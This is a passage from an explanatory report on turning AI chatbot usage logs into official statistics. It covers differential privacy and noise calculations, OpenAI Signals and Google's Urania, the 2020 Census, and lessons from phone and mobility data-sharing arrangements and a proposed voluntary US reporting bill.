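Agencies therefore publish totals and withhold any that cover too few people. AI companies do much the same. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), a study of about 15 million interactions with Google's AI products, discarded every cluster with fewer than 10 users.

A minimum group size does not protect people if everyone in the group has something sensitive in common. In a University of Washington teaching example, every patient who matches a 63-year-old man named Jose has either heart disease or lung cancer. An insurer that knows his age and sex can't tell which he has, but it knows enough to refuse him coverage.

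A more general problem is that readers can subtract one published total from another. Suppose an agency withholds totals below 10. One of its tables shows that 57 chatbot users in a town asked about bankruptcy, and another shows that 56 of them were under 80. Both totals are well above the minimum, but the difference shows that exactly one user aged 80 or over asked about bankruptcy. A neighbor who knows of only one chatbot user that age can infer that she was probably the one who asked.

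The agency could withhold the under-80 figure too. But if it also publishes figures for users under 40 and users aged 40 to 79, anyone can add them to get the missing number, so it must withhold one of those as well. It has to repeat this check for every table it has ever published, and it can't check tables that an AI company or another agency will publish next year. Combining several weak protections doesn't necessarily fix this. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that a system with layered safeguards, including a minimum cluster size, can still leak a person's private information. The test used a local copy of Anthropic's Clio and synthetic medical chats.

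### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy adds a small random error to every published count, which helps prevent people from learning about a user by subtracting one count from another. Google's pandemic mobility reports and a Facebook dataset for researchers both used it. A method is differentially private if every result it might publish is almost equally likely whether or not the database includes any one person's records. The published figures therefore reveal very little about whether a person's records were included or what they contained.

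Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, state the condition in its standard form:

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

Here *x* and *x′* are the two databases, in either order. *M* is the method that produces the noisy figures, and *E* is any set of results it might publish. Epsilon (ε) limits how far the two probabilities can differ. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for results that break this limit, and many methods set it to zero.

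Suppose a landlord thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a tenant asked a chatbot about bankruptcy. If the agency publishes its table with ε = 1 and δ = 0, the tenant's records can multiply the landlord's odds by at most e, about 2.7, which would raise the landlord's estimate to at most 23 percent. With ε = 0.1 the limit is 11 percent, and with ε = 5 it is 94 percent.

The guarantee covers only what the tenant's own records reveal. If the table shows that 80 percent of the town's restaurant owners asked about bankruptcy, and the tenant owns a restaurant, the landlord will conclude that the tenant is probably in financial trouble. The landlord could have concluded this even if the tenant had never used the chatbot.

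### How much noise a table needs

The noise depends on sensitivity, which is the most that one person's records can change the published figures. Sensitivity is 1 if each person counts once and 10 if each person can contribute up to 10 messages.

The Laplace mechanism, a standard method, adds random noise drawn from a sharply peaked curve centered on zero. The width of the curve is the sensitivity divided by ε, and the standard deviation is the width times the square root of two. If an agency counts at most 10 messages per user and sets ε = 1, the width is 10 and the standard deviation is about 14.

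This noise is 35 percent of a cell containing 40 messages, but only 0.35 percent of a cell containing 4,000. The noise will be less than 30 in either direction in 19 cases out of 20, so the agency would usually publish between 10 and 70 for the small cell, which is useless, and between 3,970 and 4,030 for the large one, which is accurate enough for nearly any purpose.

The same noise protects the woman in the bankruptcy example. If each person counts once, ε = 1 gives a standard deviation of 1.4, which is enough that the agency might publish 56 and 57 instead of the true 57 and 56. The neighbor who subtracts one from the other then gets −1 and learns nothing useful.

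A table can have many categories without needing more noise, as long as each message falls into only one of them. Adding a second table does require more noise for the same privacy protection, because it counts the same messages again.

### Protecting a message or a person

An epsilon means little unless the publisher states the unit of data it protects. *Differential Privacy Deployment Facts* reports that the most common unit is all of one person's data over all time, while Apple protects the data one person submits on one day. An AI company could protect one message, one conversation, or everything a user ever sent.

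Protecting one message requires much less noise. With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, a tenth of the figure in the example. But a person who sends 10 messages gets a guarantee of only ε = 10, because the limits for each message multiply together. At 300 messages, the guarantee is worthless. Someone who asks about a serious illness will probably send more than one message about it.

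Tumult Labs (2021), a privacy software company, presented differentially private counts of New York taxi pickups by zone, with ε = 1, based on 3.17 million records. If the guarantee protects a single trip, the noise is negligible beside the thousands of pickups in an average zone, and the counts remain useful to city planners. Protecting a driver who makes thousands of trips a year would require much more noise.

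### Repeated releases

Statistics agencies publish the same tables repeatedly, and the epsilons add up. If the agency in the example releases its table every month at ε = 1, someone who uses the chatbot all year has a guarantee of ε = 12, which allows their data to change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to e^12, or about 163,000. To keep the yearly total at ε = 1, the agency would have to release each monthly table at ε = 1/12. The standard deviation of the noise would rise from 14 to 170, which is 4 percent of the cell of 4,000 and more than four times the cell of 40.

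Adding up the epsilons of all releases gives the worst-case privacy loss. If the agency uses noise from a normal distribution and accepts a small delta, the noise needs to grow only with the square root of the number of releases. Over 12 releases this reduces the noise only slightly, because normal noise starts out larger, but the reduction is large when there are many tables. For 24 tables a month over a year, with ε = 1 for the whole year and a delta of one in a million, normal noise would have a standard deviation of about 700, compared with about 4,100 for Laplace noise.

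Noise distorts monthly changes more than monthly levels. If use in the larger cell grows by 1 percent, from 4,000 messages to 4,040, the noise in the difference between the two months has a standard deviation of 20 messages, even with the full ε = 1 for each month. An analyst could see growth of zero or 2 percent instead.

### What a cap does to heavy users

The agency in the example counts at most 10 messages per user because otherwise it would have to add enough noise to hide a person who sent 5,000. But the cap distorts the totals. Suppose 900 users each send five messages about writing, 90 send 30 messages about coding, and 10 send 500 messages about coding. The true total is 12,200 messages, of which 63 percent are about coding. With a cap of 10, the total falls to 5,500 and the coding share to 18 percent.

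Raising the cap to 500 removes the distortion but increases the noise to about 707 messages, or 6 percent of the total. This noise is a problem only because the group is small. With a thousand times as many users of each type, the noise would be 0.006 percent of the total, but a cap of 10 would still give a coding share of 18 percent. An agency should therefore use a high cap for national figures and a low one for small areas, and publish the cap each time.

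For many purposes, the publisher can avoid the problem by counting people instead of messages. Adding or removing one person changes the number of users who asked about coding by at most one, however many messages that person sends. This count would not help anyone forecast electricity demand, but it would help an economist studying which workers use AI.

Companies already limit how much data they include from heavy users for reasons other than privacy. Anthropic's survey study included at most 20 sessions per person to get a balanced picture of each respondent's habits, but the same cap would also limit sensitivity if the company added noise.

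### The noise in OpenAI Signals

The data dictionary for the first Signals release sets ε = 2 and δ = 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of messages users sent in the period (OpenAI). The privacy guarantee covers single messages. OpenAI adds normally distributed noise to every count behind 24 tables, such as topic by month or work use by subscription plan. Each message counts toward at most one cell per table and has a weight of at most 1.5. Since a message can't come from both the United States and India, it can affect only 21 of the 24 tables, which gives a combined sensitivity of √(21 × 1.5²), or about 6.87.

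OpenAI does not state how large the noise is, but its formulas allow an estimate. ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, or 79 billion a month. If OpenAI drew its monthly sample of 100,000 messages from about that many, the noise in each cell has a standard deviation of only about 2.4 sampled messages. Halving or doubling the monthly volume hardly changes this estimate.

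The noise can be this small because most of the protection comes from the sampling. OpenAI draws only about one message in 790,000, and an outsider cannot tell whether a particular message was drawn. Noise this small adds little error to the data. The small state in the earlier example had 30 messages in the monthly sample. Random sampling alone gives that count a standard deviation of about 5.5, more than twice the effect of the noise.

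The guarantee in the dictionary covers only a single message. OpenAI overstates it on its February 2026 methodology page, which describes the noise as hiding whether any one person, or even a few people, are in the data. Someone who sent 200 messages in a month gets no useful guarantee from the formula, though the practical risk to them is small because the chance that even one of the 200 entered the sample is about 1 in 4,000. These are the settings for the first release, and OpenAI may have changed them since.

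OpenAI could also keep the noise small relative to the data by classifying every message. The same formula would then give a standard deviation of about 22 messages, in cells that would typically hold millions or billions. A statistics agency with access to complete logs could therefore publish much finer tables than Signals does, with the same formal protection for each message. However, labeling that many messages would be expensive, and the agency would still need to decide how to protect people who send a lot of them.

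### Urania and Clio

Counts are relatively easy to protect because they are numbers. Clio also publishes written descriptions of clusters, and its designers thought it would be difficult to give a formal guarantee for such rich text. Liu and colleagues at Google built Urania to provide that guarantee.

Urania first has an AI model summarize each conversation, then groups similar summaries using a differentially private clustering method. It adds noise to the size of each group and drops the small ones. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each conversation in a sample, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Finally, another model writes a description of each group from its most common keywords, without seeing any conversation. This last step needs no noise because any text based only on protected figures has the same protection. The total epsilon is the sum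 of the epsilons for the earlier steps.

Clio's code was not public, so Liu and colleagues wrote a simplified version and ran both it and Urania on conversations from a public dataset. An AI judge comparing the two sets of descriptions preferred Urania's 62 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the settings. However, a model that scored each set separately gave both averages below 1.4 out of 5, which weakens this evidence.

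Other measures got much worse as privacy increased. Urania's topic overlap with the Clio copy was 0.907 with no privacy protection, 0.723 at the weakest protected setting, and 0.078 at the strongest. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting had a total epsilon of about 5, including the step that builds the keyword list. The protected method put a conversation in which someone asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian in a group called "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology," while the unprotected method put it under Russian language support. An agency tracking unusual uses of AI would learn almost nothing from the first label.

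Liu and colleagues also ran a leak test. They made up 99 ordinary conversations and one sensitive conversation about health, then ran each program 200 times, including the sensitive conversation in half of the runs. A simple detector tried to tell from the descriptions whether the sensitive conversation had been included. It scored 0.58 against the Clio copy and 0.53 against Urania, where 0.5 is guessing. They call this a clear difference, but with 100 runs of each kind, either score could easily be off by 0.04 by chance. The test also used ε = 21, which is far too high for the formal guarantee to offer much protection. The better argument for Urania is that its guarantee is mathematical and doesn't rely on a model to leave out private details.

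Google has since used Urania on real data. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people made or edited images. The total epsilon was at most 0.04 per conversation, so the epsilon for someone with 30 conversations would be about 1.2. This is a much stronger formal guarantee for a person than Signals offers. The researchers also dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations.

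The large sample made the broad results usable despite the strict privacy setting. For example, nearly 80 percent of conversations about social media trends asked for images with people in them. But the noise ruled out precise comparisons of prompt length or complexity. The study also ranks countries on differences too small to trust, such as placing Estonia, where 29.1 percent of conversations specified exact positions for objects, ahead of Finland, at 29.0 percent. For a country near the study's minimum of 100 conversations with the feature being measured, sampling error alone would be about 2.4 percentage points.

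Publishing private tables that combine attributes remains difficult. According to *SHIP* (2026), most earlier work protects one attribute at a time and publishes a separate table for each. Such tables can show how many conversations were about nursing and how many came from Ohio, but not how many conversations about nursing came from Ohio.

### The 2020 Census

The largest official use of differential privacy is the 2020 US Census. In earlier censuses, the Census Bureau mainly protected people by swapping some households' records between neighborhoods. Its staff then tried working backward from the published 2010 tables, the same subtraction problem on a national scale. They reconstructed a record of block, age, sex, race and ethnicity for each of the 308.7 million residents. By matching these records to commercial data, they correctly named about 52 million people, or 17 percent.

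For the 2020 census, the Bureau kept state populations and the number of housing units in each block exact. It added noise to nearly everything else, at every level from the nation down to the block. An algorithm then adjusted the noisy counts so that none was negative and the smaller areas added up to the larger ones. Each person appears only once in a census, so the Bureau did not need a cap. It set a total epsilon of 19.61 for the file that states use to draw electoral districts. Taken literally, this allows someone's odds of guessing right about a person to rise by a factor of up to about 330 million. Supporters reply that the Bureau divided the total among many tables and levels, so the protection for any one answer is stronger than the total suggests.

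Some critics objected to the effect on small areas. In 2021 the political scientists Christopher Kenny, Kosuke Imai and colleagues examined trial data that the Bureau had made by running the 2010 census through the new system. They found that the data systematically undercounted people in voting precincts with a mix of races or political parties. Random noise alone would make some counts too high and others too low, so they traced the bias to the adjustments the Bureau made after adding the noise.

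The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper questioned whether the Bureau needed noise. In a 2022 paper, they simulated random guesses about people's ages and sexes and concluded that chance would produce most of the matches in the Bureau's reconstruction.

The Bureau responded to the complaints about accuracy by raising epsilon from 12.2 in the trial data to 19.61. In areas of at least 500 people, it wanted the largest racial or ethnic group's share to be within five percentage points of the census count at least 95 percent of the time. It also told users to combine blocks rather than rely on single ones. John Abowd, who had led the change as the Bureau's chief scientist, answered the second criticism with colleagues in 2023. They reported that an outsider could use the 2010 tables to reconstruct every record exactly in 70 percent of blocks. Within those blocks, the outsider could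 infer with 95 percent accuracy the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from most of their neighbors, far better than guessing. The reply is convincing because people who stand out most need protection.

In a 2024 follow-up, Kenny and colleagues found that the new system's errors were similar to those from swapping and generally no larger than other census errors, but could be substantial in places with few people. They also found that the unadjusted counts were too noisy to use without statistical modeling. An agency publishing AI tables should still release both the unadjusted and adjusted counts, because adjusted figures can hide a bias that analysts could otherwise correct.

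### Which AI tables survive

The table below applies the earlier example, with a cap of 10 messages per user, to cells of different sizes. The cell sizes are illustrative, and each column assumes the agency publishes only one table.

| Table | Messages in a cell | Noise, one release at ε = 1 | Noise, monthly releases with ε = 1 for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country by broad topic | 4,000,000 | 0.0004% | 0.004% |
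| State by topic | 40,000 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| County by occupation | 4,000 | 0.35% | 4% |
| County by occupation and task | 40 | 35% | 424% |

Monthly national and state tables would easily remain accurate after noise is added, even if the agency published a dozen of them. County tables by occupation would be accurate enough to publish once a year, or perhaps every quarter for large counties. The noise would make detailed local tables useless, along with figures for rare tasks in small states. Hourly figures would also be less reliable, because a cell of 4,000 messages a month averages fewer than six per hour, well below the noise. An agency could instead combine all the month's mornings into one figure and all its evenings into another, which would keep the daily pattern and lose only the individual days.

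These calculations protect individual users but may not be enough for business data. Suppose a county's only hospital has 2,000 employees who use AI. Noise that hides one nurse will barely change the hospital's total, so a table of health care use in that county would reveal how much the hospital uses AI. To hide the hospital's use, the agency would have to treat the whole organization as one unit and add enough noise to mask all its messages.

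The same reasoning applies to AI companies' trade secrets. If an agency publishes one company's monthly total with a standard deviation of 14 messages, competitors will know that total almost exactly. Combining companies does not solve the problem when there are only a few of them. If two companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. If three report, any two can share their figures to work out the third's.

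Noise large enough to hide a company would make the statistic useless. If three companies process 60, 30 and 10 trillion tokens a day, hiding whether the largest is included, at ε = 1, would take noise with a standard deviation of about 85 trillion, against a true total of 100 trillion. Publishing only shares, as OpenAI does, keeps the totals secret but also hides growth. A company that shares its logs must therefore rely on contracts or confidentiality law to protect its commercial secrets.

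## Phone and mobility data: who processes it and who can end it

An agency does not always need to hold a company's logs to produce statistics from them. The calculation can run on the company's computers, on the agency's, in a secure environment that both can use, or at an intermediary. Agencies and researchers have tried all four with phone and travel records. The choice determines who can read individual records, but how long a statistical series lasts depends mainly on whether the company is free to stop taking part.

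### Five models of access

*Access to New Data Sources for Statistics* (Klein and Verhulst 2017), a working paper for the OECD, distinguishes five models for using company data in official statistics. With in-house production, the company calculates the tables itself. With a data transfer, it sends its records to the statistical agency. With remote access, agency staff log in to the company's systems and analyze the records there. In the fourth model, a trusted third party processes or hosts the data for both sides. In the fifth, the algorithm moves instead of the data, so the agency supplies code, the company runs it, and only the results leave the company.

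| Model | Who sees individual records | Who controls the method | Who can stop the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house production | The company | The company | The company |
| Data transfer | The company and the agency | The agency | The company |
| Remote access | The company and the agency's analysts | The agency, within the tools the company allows | The company, by closing the accounts |
| Trusted third party | The company and often the third party | The agency and the third party, by contract | The company or the third party |
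| Moving the algorithm | The company | The agency | The company, by refusing to run the code |

The last column assumes that no law or contract binds the company. If one did, the company could not simply stop under any of the five models.

Jütting (2023), of the statistics partnership PARIS21, considers in-house production hard to expand because the company must understand each user's needs, and data transfers hard to expand because they are too risky. Remote access can be fast. After the 2015 Nepal earthquake, the nonprofit Flowminder analyzed records from the phone company Ncell and within 14 days could show where unusual numbers of people had gone.

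### Google's Community Mobility Reports

On April 2, 2020, Google began publishing free tables showing how much visits to shops, parks, transit stations and workplaces had changed since the start of the year. Governments used them to see whether people were following stay-at-home orders. Epidemiologists at Imperial College London, who were advising the British government, used them to estimate how fast the virus was spreading. The newest figures in each release were about two days old, more recent than surveys could provide.

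Google made every decision about the method. According to *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* (Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues, 2020), the company counted only people who had turned on Location History, which is off by default. It compared each day's count with a baseline, the median for the same weekday between January 3 and February 6, 2020. Suppose a county's grocery stores had 700, 1,000, 1,010, 1,020 and 1,050 visitors on the five Fridays in that period. The baseline would be 1,010, and a later Friday with 505 visitors would show a 50 percent fall. Using the median kept one unusual day, such as the Friday after New Year's Day, from distorting the comparison.

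Google added Laplace noise to each count of visitors, with a standard deviation of about 13 people for countries and states and about 6 for counties. It counted each person toward at most four combinations of place and category per day at each geographic level. The total privacy loss (epsilon) across the visit, home and workplace tables was at most 2.64 for one day of a person's data. Google then dropped figures based on fewer than 100 people and those with a 5 percent or greater chance of being wrong by more than 10 percentage points.

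Google also linked the old and new figures when it changed its method, but the reports were still a poor basis for a permanent statistic. The baseline came from a few weeks of northern-hemisphere winter, so a park where visits double every summer would show a 100 percent rise in July even in a normal year. Google published only percentages, so outsiders could not tell how many people the figures covered or adjust them to match the population.

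Google said at launch that the reports would last only as long as health officials found them useful. It stopped updating them in October 2022, six months after Apple ended a similar series. Google's old tables remain available, but no government had a right to further updates.

### Estonia: a central bank and a contractor

Estonia has produced travel statistics from phone records since 2008. Kroon (2019), in *Mobile phone and credit card data*, explains that the country had joined the Schengen Area, where there are no border checks, and that Statistics Estonia had dropped its border survey because of budget cuts. The central bank, Eesti Pank, still needed to know how many people crossed the border because it compiles the balance of payments, the record of a country's transactions with the rest of the world, and tourism was about 8 percent of Estonia's economy.

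Phone companies already log roaming activity for billing. Positium, a private company that grew out of the University of Tartu, turns these records into counts of visitors. For each call, message or data session, it needs the time, the antenna, the SIM card's home country and a random code that replaces the card's identity. It assumes that a phone registered in Finland belongs to someone who lives there. According to Kroon, it classes a foreigner who comes seven or more times in a year, or stays for more than 91 days, as a worker instead of a tourist.

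Positium then scales the counts up to all travelers, using the phone companies' market shares and surveys of how people use their phones abroad. Suppose the participating companies record 60,000 Finnish phones in a month and carry 75 percent of roaming traffic, and a survey finds that every 100 visitors bring 104 phones. The estimate is 60,000 / 0.75 / 1.04, or about 76,900 visitors. If the companies' share slips to 70 percent and nobody updates the formula, the published number of tourists will fall by almost 7 percent even if tourism hasn't changed. An agency that scaled up one AI company's users would have the same problem, and AI companies' market shares change much faster.

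Eesti Pank checks the results every month against card payments, passenger counts at the port and airport, and hotel statistics. If a figure looks wrong, it asks Positium, which may ask the phone companies. Kroon reports that when nobody can find the cause, the bank replaces the figure with the one for the same period a year earlier, adjusted, for example, by the average growth in card payments and other sources. Errors have come from missing files, changes in roaming prices, travelers who use wifi instead of a phone network, and passengers on planes flying over the country.

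These checks are useful but inexact because each source counts something different. In 2025 the Port of Tallinn recorded 1,849,000 trips by Finnish passengers, while hotels and guesthouses recorded 673,000 Finnish guests, according to The Baltic Guide. Phone records can include day-trippers and people who stay with friends, who are missing from the hotel figures.

Estonia chooses its processor by open competition, and Positium has the contract until 2027, according to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *A Roadmap to Accessing Mobile Network Data for Statistics* (2025), a guide that Positium produced. The phone companies send encrypted files with coded identities. Positium still sees each phone's movements, and researchers have shown that such movements can identify people without a name, so privacy depends on the good conduct of Positium's staff as well as on the coding.

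The division of work has lasted. Eesti Pank was still publishing the series in August 2025 and had set the date of the next release (Eesti Pank's *The number of foreign tourists increased by 7% over the year* (2025)). Positium says the method is 2.5 times as cost-efficient as the old survey, though this is a claim about its own product. The bank's main risk is dependence on a company that has helped design and run the method from the start. A new contractor would have to reproduce years of Positium's adjustments, so the bank would be wise to run both systems side by side before switching.

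During the pandemic, Estonia used a different arrangement because time was short. The phone companies did simple calculations themselves, using a method Positium had written, and sent the totals to Statistics Estonia. The totals had to go through the agency because the companies did not want to show each other where their customers were. AI companies would probably also object to sharing totals with each other.

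### Indonesia: the agency writes, the phone company runs

Statistics Indonesia has used phone records to count foreign visitors since 2016. The records stay with Telkomsel, the country's largest phone company. The agency develops its method on sample data, and Telkomsel applies it to the full records. Telkomsel receives payment for staff time, storage and technology. This is close to moving the algorithm to the data, except that Telkomsel implements the method itself.

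The agency later used phone data and a digital survey to replace a domestic tourism survey that needed about 8,000 interviewers a year. The Global Partnership guide reports savings of 50 percent a year and more detailed results.

Rahmadian, Virantina and colleagues (2023), in *Big Data Governance*, found from 13 interviews that the arrangement is fragile. Phone companies restrict access to some variables. The agency gets the data through a commercial contract, so when new government purchasing rules delayed the bidding, they also delayed data collection and analysis. The two sides added a clause that lets the agency use the data for a limited time with or without a contract, but Rahmadian and colleagues doubt that this will work for long. They also report that Indonesia's 1997 statistics law does not recognize such data as a source for official statistics.

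A gap in the data would also harm estimates for later months. The method tells tourists from daily commuters by comparing each phone's location with its usual surroundings, which take at least a year of past records to establish. If the agency lost access for three months and could not recover the records, it would be working from an incomplete history for the following year.

Other countries have used different intermediaries. In Ghana, Flowminder processes records that the phone company Telecel, formerly part of Vodafone, supplies for free. Vodafone's charitable foundation provided funding. The agreement took 13 months to negotiate and sign. A digital rights group sits on the steering committee as an independent representative of the public. In The Gambia, the telecommunications regulator stores and processes the records, and the statistics office receives only totals. A regulator has more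 influence over phone companies than a statistics office does, but the companies may worry that it will use the data to police them.

### One method for several phone companies

If every phone company writes its own code, differences between their figures may come from the code. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, awarded a contract in January 2023 to build a common method (background is on Eurostat's *Multi-MNO project* page; MNO stands for mobile network operator). The project set out to write an open description of every step from raw location records to published totals, and free software to carry them out. *A Processing Pipeline for European Official Statistics* (Cerasti, 2023) describes a plan to test the software at five phone companies in four EU countries. The intended uses included statistics on tourism, population and local commuting.

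The method has separate modules, and the agencies and phone companies agree on what each module does. Struijs and Ricciato, both of Eurostat, argue that agencies need this to keep control of quality when a company does the processing. Their argument draws on the distinction between data and calculations in *Trusted smart statistics* (Ricciato, 2019). When one agency runs a whole survey, people who trust it can trust both. If a company holds the data and runs part of the calculation, the agency has to establish the quality of each separately. Outsiders can inspect the calculations if the code is open, but they can't tell from the code whether the company fed in complete records.

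The finished software has run on real data from several phone companies, and European statistical authorities may adopt it as a standard, according to the Multi-MNO project's report on its method. Eurostat posted a summary of the tests in August 2025. A shared method makes a phone company easier to replace, because a statistical agency can run the same code at a competitor, but it does not by itself oblige any company to take part.

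### Cities that require the records

New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission licenses taxis and ride-hailing companies and requires their trip records as a condition of doing business. In January 2015 the city suspended five of Uber's six dispatch bases for withholding trip records, and Uber later supplied them. The commission now receives the time, place, fare and driver pay for each trip with the largest ride-hailing companies. It publishes records of individual trips every month, giving zones instead of exact coordinates, which had helped outsiders identify taxi passengers.

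These records cover every trip, so the city doesn't have to scale up from a sample. They also support policies that averages could not. The city used trip and pay records to design a minimum pay rule for ride-hailing drivers, which took effect in 2019 and accounts for the share of working time drivers spend with a passenger.

From 2018, Los Angeles gave permits to rental scooter companies only if they sent data through the Mobility Data Specification, a standard format for exchanging vehicle locations. The city received the start and end of each ride in real time and the full route within 24 hours. In 2019 it suspended the permit of Jump, then owned by Uber, for refusing to send real-time data.

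The records did not name riders. The ACLU of Northern California, part of the civil liberties group that sued the city, argued that a trip from a home to a therapist's office could reveal who had taken it. The plaintiff, a rider named Justin Sanchez, claimed that the city was conducting an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. A trial court dismissed the case in February 2021, partly because it regarded the data as anonymous. *Clinic Files Technologists' Brief in Ninth Circuit Scooter Privacy Case* (Albert, 2021) reports that seven privacy and planning experts told the appeals court that this was a mistake.

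The city won again in the Ninth Circuit's *Justin Sanchez v. Ladot* (2022). The judges relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. Sanchez had chosen to share a location with the scooter company each time he rented. The judges also reasoned that a scooter usually goes to a different person after each ride, so its movements reveal much less than the phone location records the Supreme Court had protected in 2018. The law firm ZwillGen's *Administrative Requirement for E-Scooter Location Records Not a Fourth Amendment Search* (2022) notes that police might still need a warrant for the location history of a specific customer.

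The ruling gives only partial support to a city or agency that wants AI logs. People type messages into a chatbot voluntarily, just as Sanchez rented scooters. But an account usually belongs to one person for years, and its messages reveal far more than a scooter's route, so a court could reasonably treat the logs more like phone location records than scooter data.

### Which series ended, and why

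Uber Movement shows that a voluntary data release can be inadequate even before the company ends it. Uber launched the site in 2017 to help city planners, according to its announcement (Salzberg and a colleague). The site showed average travel times between zones and, later, speeds on some streets, and by 2021 it covered about 50 cities. The advocacy group TransitCenter argued in *Accept No Substitutes for Full Trip Data From Uber and Lyft* that the site could not replace the full trip data cities had been requesting. A planner could see that traffic on a street was slow, but not how many Uber cars were adding to it. AI companies that publish shares of usage without totals leave a similar gap. Uber has since closed the site, and planners had no agreement that could have kept it open.

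| Series | Basis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google's mobility reports | Voluntary, for the pandemic | Ended in October 2022, as the emergency faded |
| Apple's mobility reports | Voluntary, for the pandemic | Ended in April 2022 |
| Uber Movement | Voluntary | Closed by Uber |
| UK card spending index | Payments through one system | Ended in April 2025, after card processors sent fewer payments through it |
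| Estonian border survey | Public budget | Ended in about 2008, after budget cuts |
| Estonian phone statistics | National statistics law and a contractor | Running since 2008 |
| Indonesian phone statistics | Commercial contract | Running since 2016, with delays |
| New York ride-hailing records | Condition of a license | Still running |

Governments end series too, as happened with the Estonian border survey, but the voluntary releases ended soonest. The surviving series each have a public body that needs the figures for its own work. Eesti Pank can't compile the balance of payments without travel data, so it has a reason to find the money and repair the method each year, while Google had no comparable need for its mobility tables.

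An agency planning a series to last for decades should settle how the data supply can end before it publishes the first figure. Thirty days' notice would be nearly useless, because linking an old source to a new one through a full cycle of seasons takes at least 12 months of overlap, plus time to find the replacement. Two years would be reasonable. The agency should also own the code and keep the right to publish and revise past figures. It should use several companies, so that losing one leaves a smaller gap. A small survey of its own would let it check the company data and would give it a fallback if all the companies left.

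### Where AI records could be processed

A phone record shows that someone was near a clinic, while a message to a chatbot may include the diagnosis, the doctor's name and the patient's employer. That makes a full data transfer, which gave New York such complete statistics, the worst arrangement for conversations. It suits records without message text, such as monthly totals of tokens and spending, or the business customer lists that an agency would match to its register.

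OpenAI Signals and the Anthropic Economic Index are already produced in-house and have the same weakness as Google's mobility reports. Remote access would give an agency more control. OpenAI's program for outside researchers is similar, though it never includes conversations. Agency analysts who could read real messages could check the labels properly, but the agency could lose the public's trust if even a few people read chats about illness or debt.

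An intermediary would help most with keeping companies' data secret from one another. Each AI company could send its totals to a statistics agency, which would publish only the sum, as Statistics Estonia did with the phone companies. This would hide little if only two or three companies took part.

An intermediary could also count people who use several AI products. The companies would agree on a secret key, use it to turn each customer's email address into a code, and send only the codes. The intermediary would see which codes appeared on more than one list. Without the key, it couldn't recover the addresses by testing guesses, as an outsider did with New York's taxi numbers. The count would miss anyone who uses a different address for each product. The OECD's *National statistical offices as emerging trusted intermediaries in data governance* (2025) finds that statistics offices would need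 more resources to take on such roles.

For the conversations themselves, moving the algorithm is the best fit. The company would keep the text and run the agency's code on it.

| Step | Where it could run | What the agency would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Choose eligible messages and draw a sample | The company, using agency code | Numbers of messages included and excluded, with reasons |
| Label each message by task | The company, using a model and instructions the agency has fixed | The labels given to test conversations that the agency wrote |
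| Cap heavy users, add up the labels and add noise | The company, using agency code | Noisy totals |
| Match business customers to the register | The agency | Names, addresses and purchases, without messages |
| Combine companies, scale up and adjust for seasons | The agency | Totals from every company |

The agency could choose a small model that anyone can download and give every company an identical copy. Different classifiers would then no longer cause differences between the companies' task shares, and a company's product updates would not disturb the series. A company that labels a million messages a month, with the model reading 2,000 tokens for each, would pay $500 a month at 25 cents per million tokens. The agency would have to replace the model occasionally as people found new uses for AI, and run the old and new versions together for a year each time.

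Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers already works partly in this way. Anthropic could remove results or drop a question, and disputes would arise over such decisions. A company needs to inspect an agency's code, because a careless query could extract one person's messages. But if it can reject any query it dislikes, it controls the method again. The agreement should list the permitted reasons for refusal, such as a specific privacy risk, and name an outside expert to settle disagreements within a few weeks, so that they don't delay the monthly release.

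## Voluntary reporting

An agency can run its code on an AI company's records only if the company agrees or is legally required to allow it. Under voluntary reporting, a company can refuse, or stop later, without penalty. The United States and Australia took this approach with AI companies in 2026. Household surveys and payroll records offer some evidence of how voluntary reporting is likely to turn out.

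### The Workforce Transparency Act

The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (S. 4476) would invite AI companies and their larger customers to send usage statistics to the Labor Department, which would combine and publish them. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on April 30, 2026.

An AI company may report if it develops, deploys or offers an AI system to consumers or businesses. The bill excludes systems that a firm makes mainly for its own use, systems used only for academic or non-commercial research, and tools with one narrow technical function. Businesses, governments and institutions that buy AI may also report, but only if they have a negotiated contract covering data use, confidentiality or disclosure. A small firm that signed up online under standard terms has no such contract, so only the AI company that supplies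 it could report its use.

The definition covers software makers and cloud platforms as well as AI developers, so several companies could report the same request. The bill has no rule to prevent double counting, so the Labor Department would have to write one.

The bill asks for four kinds of data, as far as is "reasonably feasible":

- how interactions divide among broad tasks, such as writing, coding and translation
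- the same breakdown by state or metropolitan area
- the same breakdown by adult age range
- changes in these patterns over time

The department would set the task categories through public rulemaking. The list closely resembles what OpenAI Signals already publishes, so OpenAI could easily take part by sending figures it has already calculated. But the government would then learn little new from OpenAI.

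The list doesn't include totals, although a company could volunteer them. It also doesn't define "interaction", so one company could count conversations and another could count messages. Despite the bill's title, the list does not cover hiring, pay or occupations. The database might show that Ohioans increasingly use AI for writing, but not whether Ohio firms employ fewer writers.

#### The delay and the first submission

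Companies could submit only data at least 91 days old. On December 30, 2026, for example, a company could send figures up to September 30. The bill gives no reason for the delay, which presumably protects commercially sensitive information. The delay would make the government slower to publish figures than the companies. OpenAI had already published September's figures in October.

In its first submission, a company could include data for the two years before it joined. Combined with the 91-day rule, this gives about 21 months of history, enough to compare nine months with the same months a year earlier. If the combined figures jump when a new company joins, the department could also use this history to recalculate the earlier months with that company included.

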